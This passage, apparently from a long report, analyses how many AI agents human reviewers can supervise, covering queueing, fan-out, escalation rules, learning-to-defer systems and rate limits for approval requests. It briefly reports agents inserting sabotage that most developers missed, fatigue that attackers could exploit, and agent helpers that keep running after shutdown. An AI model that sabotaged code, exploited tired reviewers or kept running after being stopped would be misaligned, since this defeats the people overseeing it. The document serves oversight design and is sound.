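Agents' requests probably resemble the lower rows more than the upper ones. A reviewer can grant permission to read a file in seconds but needs several minutes to read a clean-up script, and requests that arrive in the meantime have to wait. Requests are also likely to come in bursts when someone starts several agents at nine o'clock or when one agent sends eleven contract questions overnight. A company that plans with averages alone will therefore underestimate the delays, especially for its busiest reviewers.

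Work that comes back for repair is another source of variation. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can reduce the average time people spend on a task and still lengthen the queue, an effect they call the variance wedge. Suppose a team gets two jobs an hour and does each by hand in 25 minutes. By the paper's formula, a job waits 62 minutes on average before anyone starts it. Now suppose agents do the work and the team checks each result in ten minutes, but one result in twenty is wrong and takes another three hours to fix. The average time per job falls from 25 minutes to 19, which would look like a success to a manager who tracked only that figure, but the average wait rises to 86 minutes because one long repair delays every job behind it.

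### Agents that stop and agents that carry on

In the simple model, agents send new requests at the same rate no matter how many are still open. But an agent stopped at an approval gate can't send another request until someone answers its last one, so sixteen such agents can have at most sixteen requests open.

Suppose each agent works for half an hour on average, asks a question and stops. Tom still needs two minutes per question. The times in the table include those two minutes.

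| Agents | Time to an answer if agents carry on | Time to an answer if agents stop | Share of time that stopping agents lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | 12% |
| 14 | 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 16% |
| 16 | keeps growing | 7 minutes | 20% |
| 30 | keeps growing | 30 minutes | 50% |

The agents that stop get faster answers because each one sends nothing while it waits, so fewer requests arrive when Tom falls behind. But the company loses the time those agents spend waiting. With sixteen agents, about thirteen are working at any moment. With thirty agents, only fifteen are working, so the extra fourteen add the work of just two. Fifteen is the limit because Tom can give only 30 answers an hour, and each answer gives an agent half an hour of work.

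Agents that keep working while they wait for a reply lose no time, but thirty of them would send 60 requests an hour. Tom would end an eight-hour day with about 240 unanswered requests, which is another full day's work. Finished work often piles up in the same way, since an agent can submit one pull request and start on the next. If an agent guessed an answer so it could continue, it may also have to redo everything it built on the guess when a late reply arrives.

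When agents stop to wait for an answer, the queue is limited, but a reviewer who approves quickly gets more requests. Ines's four agents each worked for about three minutes between requests, and she answered forty in half an hour. If she had read each one for a minute, the agents would have waited longer and she would have received at most thirty, so clicking "allow" without reading brought her at least ten extra requests. Anthropic found that agents spend about 80% of interactive sessions waiting for a person, which suggests that many of them stop too.

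Some agents can continue with part of a task while they wait for an answer to a question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that each lack a piece of information and share one person they can ask. For example, an agent buying parts may not know the longest acceptable delivery time but can still compare suppliers' prices. It can also search old orders for the answer and withdraw its question if the answer is there.

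In this model, an agent with other work to do is sometimes better off asking early, because the person can reply while it works. The queue is still limited because each task is missing only one piece of information, so it leads to only one question. This suggests that agents don't have to stop work to keep the queue short, provided they can't send a second question while the first is open. The person's answers are always correct in the model, so it can't show what happens when someone replies in a hurry.

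### Fan-out

Researchers who study robots asked how many of them one person could control long before anyone ran several AI agents at once. They call the number fan-out. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculated it from neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and the time a person needs to deal with it:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

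For Tom, this is (30 + 2)/2, or sixteen agents. A year later, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used a simpler version:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot makes progress after a command, whether or not anyone is watching it. Using activity time gives 30/2, or fifteen. The two results are compatible if the agents stop while Tom deals with them. With perfect timing, he could rotate through sixteen agents, with fifteen working while he attends to the other. The queueing calculation also gave a ceiling of fifteen.

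Olsen and Wood preferred activity time because their measurements of neglect time had been too optimistic. They had placed simulated robots at random spots and timed how long each could keep going by itself. In actual use, people stepped in much earlier because they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to get around an obstacle. A company would make the same mistake if it assumed that its staff would leave an agent alone for as long as it can run by itself.

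Interaction time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Giving the command is usually a small part. Choosing and remembering take longer as people supervise more robots, which partly limits fan-out. If switching between jobs raises Tom's two minutes to three, his fan-out falls from fifteen to ten.

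Making an agent more independent doesn't always raise fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that could work alone for a long time but needed such elaborate instructions that it would take up more attention overall. Time spent checking finished work can also cancel the gain. If an agent runs for an hour instead of half an hour and produces twice as much code to check, activity time and interaction time both double, and one person can supervise no more agents than before.

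### What drone operators failed to notice

The original formulas assume that a person sees at once when a robot needs help and is free to give it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a drone spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time includes the time a drone queues while the operator helps another one, and the time before the operator notices that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell attribute the unnoticed waiting to a loss of situation awareness, meaning the operator no longer has an accurate picture of what is going on. If Tom's agents waited four minutes on average, his fan-out would fall from 16 to 30/(2 + 4) + 1, or 6.

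They tested this with twelve people, most of them military officers or cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew by themselves, but the operators had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven such events and one with thirteen. Different groups used different planning software. The simplest version showed the schedule as a table of text, and the most automated one armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

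Most of the delay came from problems that operators hadn't noticed. Unnoticed waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in the queue and 82 seconds for dealing with a drone. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the harder session into their formula, the number of drones one person could control fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software.

The 36% fall came from the most automated version. Its operators had little to do, but they still failed to notice some drones that needed a new plan. An AI agent that announces an action and goes ahead unless somebody objects could cause the same problem. Another version warned operators of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones already in trouble. A dashboard for AI agents might distract supervisors in a similar way.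 Only three people used each version, so the experiment can't establish which design is best.

The corrected formula also counts an agent's waiting time as if it used up the operator's time. This makes sense for a drone flying into danger, because the delay is itself a failure. An agent paused at an approval gate only loses time. Tom could supervise sixteen such agents and answer each one carefully if the company accepted the delay. The lower number is the better guide for agents that keep working without pausing for approval, since they can do damage before anyone notices.

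### How busy a reviewer should be

Operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time, according to three studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell. One of these, by Cummings and Guerlain, was about supervising autonomous vehicles. Being busy includes noticing a problem and thinking about it as well as pressing buttons.

For Tom, 70% means 21 requests an hour, or about ten agents. By the simple queueing formula, an agent would then wait just under seven minutes on average for an answer. Queueing theory also supports a similar limit, to keep delays down, but it has no special threshold at 70% because delays grow steadily faster as utilisation rises. The 70% figure concerns how well people perform.

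The figure is a reasonable starting point for planning but not a precise limit for reviewers, because operators in simulations watch a display and react to events, which is unlike reading a contract for twenty minutes. Performance also need not collapse at a particular point. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings simulate an operator whose attention varies with utilisation. A company could look for its own limit by comparing how many mistakes reviewers miss in quiet and busy hours.

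Most people who use agents also can't spend the whole day supervising them. Ines wants to spend half her time on her own code. If she applies the 70% limit to the other half, she has 21 minutes an hour for agents. One agent that works for three minutes and then needs a minute of reading takes up 15 minutes an hour, so she can supervise only one properly, but she was running four. Tom can manage ten because his agents ask for input much less often and he has no other work.

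### How many AI agents people actually run

Most people seem to run few agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, during one week in June 2026. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once, and most of the others peaked at two. Within OpenAI, 29% of users peaked at five or more. Agents counted as simultaneous if they overlapped for more than 30 seconds. Someone who peaked at five might therefore have usually run one or two.

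*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (METR, 2026) covers seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. The heaviest user ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once while working with agents, and the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. People saved more time on their tasks when they ran more agents, but they may have run more agents on tasks that were easier to hand over. They may also have used the extra agents for less valuable work.

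Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced developers at Microsoft, eight of whom typically ran three agent sessions at once. Most had started doing so to fill the time spent waiting for a single agent. One developer who ran five or six described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Developers often failed to notice that an agent had stopped with a question or an error, as the drone operators overlooked drones. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes a developer who assigned other agents to detect when one was stuck.

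To see whether better displays would help, Long and colleagues built a tool that plans which jobs can run side by side and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers spent 20 minutes on one set of programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes on another without it. With the tool, the highest number of agents they ran at once rose from 2.3 to 3.25 on average, and they completed 5.7 of six tasks instead of 4.2. This fits Cummings and Mitchell's model, in which unnoticed waiting reduces the number of machines a person can handle. But the tool also helped people plan, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from noticing sooner that agents needed attention.

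The developers did not feel significantly more in control with the tool. The experiment also didn't require them to review any code, so it measured how many agents they could keep working rather than how many they could check. The difference matters because, in a study of more than 100 developers cited by Long and colleagues, 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted, most often because they had barely reviewed the code.

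Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, argues from experience as a software engineer that the right number of agents is the number a person can properly review, which for most people is "a low single digit". The fan-out formula can produce a similar number. Suppose each agent finishes a pull request every hour and a developer follows GitHub's ten-minute review routine. Dividing 60 by 10 gives a fan-out of six, which the 70% limit reduces to four, even for a developer who only reviews.

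That is close to what the developers at Microsoft do, but it is weak support for the formula, because an agent that finishes every half hour would give a fan-out of three and one that finishes every three hours would give eighteen. None of these studies reports both how long agents work between requests and how long people need to answer properly, so none can test the prediction. A company could record both for its own agents, but it would have to time reviewers who read carefully, because a reviewer who approves in five seconds would appear able to supervise hundreds of agents.

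## Which decisions should an agent pass to a person?

Tom can answer about 21 requests an hour and still judge each one properly. His agents may take hundreds of actions in that hour, so most of those actions have to go ahead without him, and Tolland Pumps has to decide which ones he sees.

### Sorting actions by risk

Most advice sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them, how much damage they could do and how likely the agent is to get them right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) turns this into a rule that an agent should escalate if its chance of success is below a set threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the action would cost more than the agent may spend by itself. The guide's examples of irreversible actions are sending emails, deleting files and making purchases.

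The rule can produce many pointless requests. If an agent emails 200 delivery confirmations a day, all 200 need approval, because nobody can unsend an email. The agent's estimate of its own chance of success may also be wrong. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that an unsure agent should prefer reversible actions and require a stronger reason for irreversible ones. For example, an agent that archives old files instead of deleting them may not need to ask anyone.

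Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends three tiers of human oversight to companies that build agents. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* defines the tiers by impact and reversibility. The examples in the table are from Tolland Pumps.

| Tier | Kind of action | Example | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low risk and reversible | Running the web shop's tests | Goes ahead |
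| Notify | Medium risk | Correcting a product description on the live website | Goes ahead and tells the person in charge |
| Approve | High risk or irreversible | Deleting a folder of customers' drawings | Waits for permission |

AWS advises companies to build the tiers into software that checks each action before the agent can carry it out, rather than only setting them out in a policy document. A request for approval should describe the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and what the agent has done so far. If nobody answers in time, the software should pass the request to a second reviewer or fall back on a safe default, which for the drawings would mean leaving them where they are.

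The difficult part is putting an action in the right tier. Running a script is routine, so software that checked only the command would have let Ines's clean-up script run without her approval. The software would have to determine what the script deletes, or keep scripts away from the drawings entirely.

A company can also move an action to a lower tier by making it safer. If the file server keeps deleted folders for 30 days, deleting the drawings becomes reversible, and a notification may be enough, provided someone notices a mistaken deletion within that time. Tom then has one fewer request to answer, and the company takes on little extra risk.

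Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, 1,000 actions a day would include about eight irreversible ones, few enough for Tom to review easily. But Claude made the estimates, often without knowing what happened in the customer's other systems, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. A company whose agents write to customers all day will have a much larger share of irreversible actions.

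### Comparing the harm avoided with the cost of review

Tiers treat every action in a category alike. A more exact rule is to escalate an action when the harm that a review can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of the review:

p × L × d > c + a

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the loss if it is, and d is the chance that the reviewer would catch a harmful action. c is the cost of the reviewer's time, and a is the loss from taking the reviewer's attention away from other items.

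Suppose a reviewer's time costs £60 an hour, so a two-minute review costs £2, and the reviewer catches 80% of problems. An action with a 1% chance of causing £5,000 of damage is worth escalating, because the review prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × £5,000 × 0.8 = £40. For an action with a 0.1% chance of causing £500 of damage, a review would save only 40p on average, so the agent should go ahead without one.

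The cost of a person's attention depends on what else is waiting. With fourteen requests open, a two-minute review delays the other thirteen by a total of 26 minutes. At 10p per minute of delay, that adds £2.60 and raises the cost of the review from £2 to £4.60. The cost would be far higher if one of the thirteen were as urgent as Ruth's Friday clause.

The formula also shows how approval by reflex makes a review less valuable. If Tom is tired and catches only 20% of harmful actions, the value of his review falls from £40 to £10, and if he catches none, it falls to zero, however dangerous the action.

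*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar rule for a junior AI agent that can hand its task to a more reliable senior one. At the last step of a task, the junior agent should escalate if

b < q − γ/L

where b is the chance that its own answer is right, q is the chance that the senior agent's answer is right, γ (gamma) is the cost of escalating and L is the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose the senior agent is right 95% of the time and escalating costs £2. If a mistake costs £1,000, the junior agent should escalate whenever it is less than 94.8% sure. If a mistake costs £20, the threshold drops to 85%. Earlier in the task the threshold is higher, because escalating also saves the cost of the steps that the junior agent has yet to take. The same calculation works when the senior is a person, except that a person's reliability changes during the day.

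Wang and colleagues calculate the loss that agents cause each other by taking up the attention of a person they share. In the simplest case, two agents can do nothing more until the person answers. The loss is then the less urgent agent's loss per period of delay, multiplied by the average number of periods until the person is free. If the person is available half the time, the average wait is two periods. If one agent loses 4 per period of delay and the other loses 1, the result is 1 × 2 = 2.

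They tested a policy that uses these prices on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. On average, it cost between 18% and 31% less than three simple rules, one of which was always to ask. It cost only 1.1% less than a policy that ignored the effect on other tasks, so much of the improvement came from better decisions about each task separately. With 48 tasks, that difference rose to 12.1%. A company with a few agents per person can therefore treat each request separately without losing much, but one with dozens should take the whole queue into account. Wang and colleagues mention a simple way to do this: the restaurant booking company OpenTable can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight.

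They also warn against judging agents by how rarely they ask. In their model, letting agents withdraw questions they had answered themselves lowered the total cost, even though the best policy sometimes had agents ask more often.

A company can roughly estimate p and L for each type of action, though not for every command an agent runs, and use those estimates to set the tiers. The 200 delivery confirmations would then go out without approval, because a mistake in one would do little harm, even though nobody can take back a confirmation once it is sent.

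### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a machine-learning method for choosing whether a model or a person should handle a case. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces it to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 studied character-recognition systems that could decline to answer. Such a system hands over the cases it is unsure about, even if the person would do worse. David Madras and colleagues therefore proposed in 2018 that the system also learn how often the person gets each kind of case right. It then defers when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model.

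Suppose a model that matches payments to invoices is 70% sure of a match, and Farid is right about such payments 60% of the time. A system that considered only the model's confidence might send him the payment. One that had learned when to defer would keep it, because Farid is less likely to be right than the model. To learn when to defer, the system needs a record of past cases with the correct answers and the answers people gave.

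The basic method doesn't limit how much work each person gets, so an expert who is better than the model and all other colleagues at everything gets every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with DeCCaF, a system that estimates how likely each expert is to be right about each case, then assigns a whole batch at once so that nobody exceeds their limit.

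The test of DeCCaF used artificial bank account applications, based on real ones, and nine simulated fraud analysts. Of the applications, 1.1% were fraudulent. Six scenarios varied how many applications the bank flagged for review and how costly it was to reject an honest customer compared with accepting a fraudster. DeCCaF reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average and did better than an earlier deferral method in five scenarios. In the other, it was no better than assigning cases at random.

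Alves and colleagues point out that the system may send the hardest cases to the best analyst, who then makes more mistakes than analysts with easier cases and looks worse in a performance review.

DeCCaF limits how many cases analysts get, but assumes that they are as accurate on the last case as on the first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in FALCON, a system described in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. The simulated reviewer's accuracy depends on how many cases they have already handled. It rises briefly as they warm up, then declines slowly, then quickly, and finally levels off. FALCON learns to factor in this workload, so it can save a fresh reviewer for hard cases and give the model more work as the reviewer tires.

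The tests used four sets of images, showing everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone and scenes that evoke emotions. Each system's score was its average accuracy over all possible ways of dividing the work between model and person. FALCON scored 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than the best earlier method. Adjusting for fatigue helped most when people tired rapidly. On the everyday objects, FALCON's lead was 5.0 points in that case, but only 0.8 when people stayed accurate throughout.

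Zhang and colleagues also tried a fatigue curve from a study of radiologists, whose rate of correctly recalling patients fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON still did best, but the person was again simulated. The system also treats every case as equally tiring, although reviewing a contract tires Ruth more than a request to read a file tires Ines.

Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether the person's recent answers were right, instead of assuming a particular curve. They tested it partly by replaying 200 answers from each of three people who had labelled photographs. The system was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points more accurate than ordinary learning to defer, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

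Tracking a reviewer's accuracy is harder with agents, because a company may not learn for weeks whether an approval was right. If the system rarely passes cases to someone, it also can't detect when their accuracy has recovered. Mou and colleagues add that an employer could misuse the records to monitor staff, and that human oversight shrinks whenever the system rates a person as unreliable and takes over more cases. For an irreversible action, waiting until a reviewer is rested is safer than letting the agent decide because the reviewer is tired.

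### When more review lets more harm through

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applied these ideas to approval gates for programming agents. Turan, an independent researcher, labelled 125 actions by hand as safe, in need of approval, or so dangerous that the agent should never take them. Most were deliberately difficult, including 54 that were ambiguous (such as installing a software package), 23 that were disguised or hostile, and 12 that looked alarming but were harmless.

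Software called a guard gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and an AI model for the rest. It escalated every action that scored at or above a threshold. Turan assigned a cost to each outcome:

| Correct label | Number of actions | Cost if the agent goes ahead | Cost if the guard escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 52 | 5 | 0 |
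| Should be blocked | 31 | 50 | 1 |

These penalties strongly favour escalation. Escalating an action adds a penalty of 1, whether the action is safe or should be blocked. Letting it go ahead adds, on average, 50 times the chance that it is dangerous, so escalating is better whenever that chance is above 2%. The policy with the lowest penalty escalated almost everything. To let no dangerous action through, the guard also had to escalate nearly all the safe ones.

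The cost table takes no account of reviewers' mistakes, so Turan then added a reviewer who gets tired. The chance that this reviewer catches a dangerous action at the ℓth review is

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope·max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. Up to that point the reviewer catches everything. After it, reliability falls by the slope, 0.02, with each further review until it reaches a minimum, r_min, of 0.2. For someone who can do 25 reviews before tiring, reliability at the 50th review is

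r(50) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (50 − 25)) = max(0.2, 0.5) = 0.5

This reviewer misses half of the dangerous actions at that point, and four out of five from the 65th review onwards. Turan tried different thresholds to find the share of actions that the guard should escalate:

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
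|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When C is 25, the safest policy escalates 80 of the 125 actions and lets through about 35 of the 83 that are dangerous or need approval. Escalating all 125 lets through about 47 of those 83.

Escalating fewer actions helps only if most of the actions the guard leaves out are safe. The reviewer becomes less reliable as reviews accumulate, and by the formula, average reliability is about 65% over 80 reviews and 48% over 125. But even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so a guard that left out actions at random would let more dangerous actions through. When the guard leaves out mostly safe actions, the dangerous ones reach the reviewer sooner, while the reviewer is still alert.

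The result also depends on how steeply reliability falls, which Turan assumed rather than measured. The radiologists' decline was much gentler. If a reviewer's reliability started at 78% and fell linearly at the radiologists' rate, cutting the reviews from 125 to 80 would raise average reliability by less than three percentage points. Escalating fewer actions would then be safer only if the guard wrongly allowed fewer than about 4% of the dangerous ones. On the other hand, Turan unrealistically assumed that the reviewer starts out perfect.

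Turan acknowledges that the reviewers were simulated and that only a study of real people could show how fast reviewers tire. The finding is therefore a reason for a company to test whether its reviewers do worse late in a long series of requests. It doesn't justify escalating 64% of the company's agents' actions, particularly as an ordinary day's work contains far fewer dangerous actions than this test set.

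People may also disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the actions as three personas, a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled only 45 safe. Disagreement between AI personas is weak evidence about people, but it illustrates that a company has to decide how much risk it accepts before it can judge how well a guard works.

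### What users do in practice

Many users reduce the number of approvals themselves. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic has also built a classifier to replace many of the approval prompts because of approval fatigue, as *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains.

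Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work between one stop and the next. Anthropic interprets the higher rate as a shift from approving each step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the numbers could have other explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also requires approval by default, so some people may have taken a while to find the setting that turns it off. And an agent needs interrupting more often if nobody has checked its earlier steps. The study didn't measure whether people stopped the actions that mattered, so it can't show that watching is as safe as approving.

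The agent's own questions make up a large part of its exchange with people. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This suggests that it has some sense of when it is unsure, although Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Sorting actions into tiers will therefore not affect most of these stops, so a company needs a separate rule for questions, such as having the agent search its records before it asks.

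Anthropic also found that people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Complex tasks aren't always riskier, but where they are, people are doing the opposite of the decision rule by giving more attention to small edits than to larger jobs.

### The case against asking less

If the guard wrongly classes an action as safe, no person has the chance to stop it, whereas a tired reviewer might still have noticed something odd. A company also has a financial reason to believe that its reviewers see too many requests, because approvals slow down the agents it pays for.

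The reply is that a person has limited attention, and harmless requests use it up before the dangerous one arrives. Turan adds that someone could exploit a reviewer's fatigue. But this argument holds only if reviewers become much less reliable as they tire, the guard is good at recognising safe actions, and reviewers spend the time saved reading the remaining requests. If Tolland Pumps halves Tom's requests and then gives him twice as many agents, he is as busy as before and more actions go ahead without review.

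The company can also respond to overload by running fewer agents or letting them wait. This is better than letting more actions through if the company can't tell safe actions from dangerous ones.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It says people need to be able to intervene when it matters. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from lighter rules, but requiring approval for everything would indeed produce many approvals like Ines's. Relying on people to intervene suits programming, where they can test and undo most changes. It doesn't work for a payment or an email to a customer, which the agent will already have sent by the time anyone intervenes.

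A company that escalates less can check what it misses by reading a random sample of the actions that went ahead without review. This is slow when harm is rare. Each day, the detector at Tolland Pumps left 892 actions unflagged, one of them harmful, so a person reading 20 of them a day would find a harmful one about every 45 days.

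## How can the flow of requests be kept within what people can handle?

Even if Tolland Pumps escalates only the decisions that deserve a person's attention, too many can arrive at once. The company can put software between its agents and its reviewers to control how many requests get through and when. The number of decisions to make stays the same, so the software has to make agents wait, stop them from asking or send their questions to somebody else, and each of these has drawbacks.

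### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests may reach a reviewer in a given time. In a common design, the token bucket, each request uses one token, and new tokens arrive at a steady rate. If no tokens are left, the request waits for the next one. The bucket holds only a fixed number of tokens, which limits how many requests can reach the reviewer at once after a quiet night.

Suppose Nadia in purchasing needs four minutes to answer a question properly. The company gives her a bucket that holds five tokens and refills at ten an hour, or one every six minutes. Ten questions take her 40 minutes, which leaves a third of each hour free. At nine o'clock, an agent that has compared suppliers' offers overnight sends her 40 questions. Five reach her at once. The other 35 follow at six-minute intervals, so the last one arrives at half past twelve, 3.5 hours after the agent sent it. The most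 that can ever reach her in a period of t hours is:

5 + 10t requests

That is 15 in an hour or 85 in an eight-hour day.

Without the limit, Nadia could have answered the questions back to back and started the last one at 11:36. The limit makes her answers slower, but she has time for other work and is not under pressure from an inbox of 40 questions. The backlog still exists in the software, where people may overlook it, and it will keep growing if agents keep sending more than ten questions an hour.

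The bucket also handles all requests the same way, so urgent ones need a separate route. If the last of the 40 questions concerns an offer that expires at ten o'clock, Nadia receives it two and a half hours too late.

Counting requests can be misleading too, because ten of Ruth's contract questions take 3 hours and 20 minutes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where mistakes are expensive, compares the reviewer time available with the time all the items need. Ruth has only 82% of the time she needs for her eleven questions that morning, so she must either leave two contracts unread or read all eleven less thoroughly. Each token could stand for a minute of reviewing rather than for one request, but the software would have to estimate how long each request will take.

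The limit also has to apply per reviewer rather than per agent. If twenty agents may each send ten requests an hour, one person could still receive 200.

### Fewer agents, or agents that slow down

A company can also cap how many agents run at once. This limits the queue if agents stop until they get an answer. It does much less if they carry on, because one agent can then send many questions, as when a single agent sent Ruth eleven overnight. The cap must also include the helpers that agents start. Reid and colleagues recommend capping the number of these helpers and how often they call other software, though mainly to limit the damage if they keep running after someone shuts down the agent in charge.

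Osmani, who argues that people should run only as many agents as they can review, explains the limit with Amdahl's law. This is a rule from computing about jobs in which one part can't be split up. Suppose a person's judgement takes up a fifth of the work, and agents share the rest equally. The time needed, as a fraction of the original, is:

0.2 + 0.8 / number of agents

Eight agents make the work 3.3 times as fast and twenty make it 4.2 times as fast, but no number of agents can make it more than five times as fast. Osmani also says that self-contained jobs can run in the background until the final check, but jobs that are mostly judgement, such as tracking down a strange bug, should not run side by side at all.

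Many companies limit how far an agent can go alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 agent systems in use, 68% of which ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Short runs limit how much unchecked work can build up, but they interrupt people more often. A 100-step task needs ten interventions if a person intervenes every ten steps, and two if they intervene every fifty.

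With backpressure, the number of waiting requests controls the agents' pace. For example, the software could hold new jobs when Tom has five requests open and release them when he is down to two. The gap between the two numbers keeps the agents from constantly stopping and starting. Unlike a fixed rate limit, backpressure adapts when Tom is slower than usual or at lunch.

But backpressure relies on the length of the queue, and Ines kept hers empty by approving requests without reading them, so it would have let her agents continue at full speed. To protect a reviewer like her, the software also needs some measure of whether she is reading the requests.

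### Duplicates, urgent requests and silence

When several agents send the same request, software can merge the requests into one question for the reviewer and pass the answer to every agent. If four of Ruth's eleven contracts contain the same liability clause, one answer could cover all four and save her an hour. But requests with the same wording may differ in substance. One of the four contracts could be subject to foreign law, or two requests to "delete the temporary folder" could refer to different folders. The reviewer therefore has to see everything the answer will apply to.

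A priority lane lets urgent requests bypass the ordinary queue. Nadia's could have separate tokens, perhaps two an hour, so the question about the expiring offer would reach her at nine. The lane soon becomes useless if senders decide what counts as urgent, as the sales agent did when it marked all eleven questions urgent. It needs its own limit and a test of urgency that software can check, such as a deadline within 24 hours. Routine requests can also wait indefinitely behind a steady supply of urgent ones, unless their priority rises as they age.

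A time-out limits how long a request can stay open before the software applies a default. Doing nothing is a safe default for the folder of customers' drawings, but it lets the Friday clause lapse if nobody answers Ruth's question about it. The software should pass a request like Ruth's to a second person well before the deadline. Approval is a dangerous default, because the further reviewers fall behind, the more actions go ahead unchecked.

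Time-outs can also add to the load. If the software cancels a request after ten minutes and the agent sends it again each time, one question becomes six requests in an hour. A repeated request should replace the earlier one and keep its place in the queue.

### A budget for each reviewer

The August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, combines several of these mechanisms in a rule for protecting reviewers. The report is mostly about agents from different organisations dealing with each other, but it treats oversight saturation, in which reviewers stop checking properly because agents outpace them, as a problem even for an organisation that controls all its agents.

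Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by risk level and period. Suppose Tom reviews requests full-time, and the company plans to fill 70% of his eight-hour day, or 336 minutes, with reviews. His daily limit could be 12 high-risk requests at ten minutes each and 54 others at four minutes each. If 20 high-risk requests arrive one day, they take 200 minutes, leaving time for only 34 others.

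When the load exceeds the budget, the system must delay requests, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Tom's remaining 20 requests could wait until the next day, the company could pause the agents that send them, or a colleague could spend 80 minutes on them. Delaying requests and pausing agents work immediately, but adding reviewers takes longer unless trained colleagues are already available. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that training, tools and hiring can't raise capacity as fast as AI output can grow.

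To detect overload, Reid and colleagues would track six quantities. The table gives an example of a warning sign for each.

| Quantity | Example of a warning sign |
|---|---|
| Age of requests in the queue | Requests wait longer every day |
| Approvals per hour | The reviewer approves more than anyone could read |
| Dwell time (how long a reviewer spends on an item) | Seconds on items that need minutes |
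| Escalation rate | It rises sharply after agents get a new kind of work |
| Override rate (how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes) | It falls towards zero as the load rises |
| Detection rate for seeded errors | Reviewers miss more of them on busy days |

Ines would have scored excellently on queue age, but her 80 approvals an hour, each after a few seconds, would have revealed the problem. Most of these measures are ambiguous by themselves, because a short dwell time can mean the requests are easy and a low override rate can mean the agents are good. Seeded errors, which are known mistakes that a company places among real requests, are a more direct test. Reid and colleagues suggest having people judge some past cases with enough time and resources, then comparing the results with what reviewers catch under their normal load.

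The report also says reviewers should be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools or undo its actions, as well as approve requests. Better tools for searching and summarising agents' logs would help reviewers too. The organisation should leave some decisions to people, to maintain their skills. The report gives no figures for a sustainable load and describes no trial of the rule, so each company would have to find out how much its reviewers can handle.

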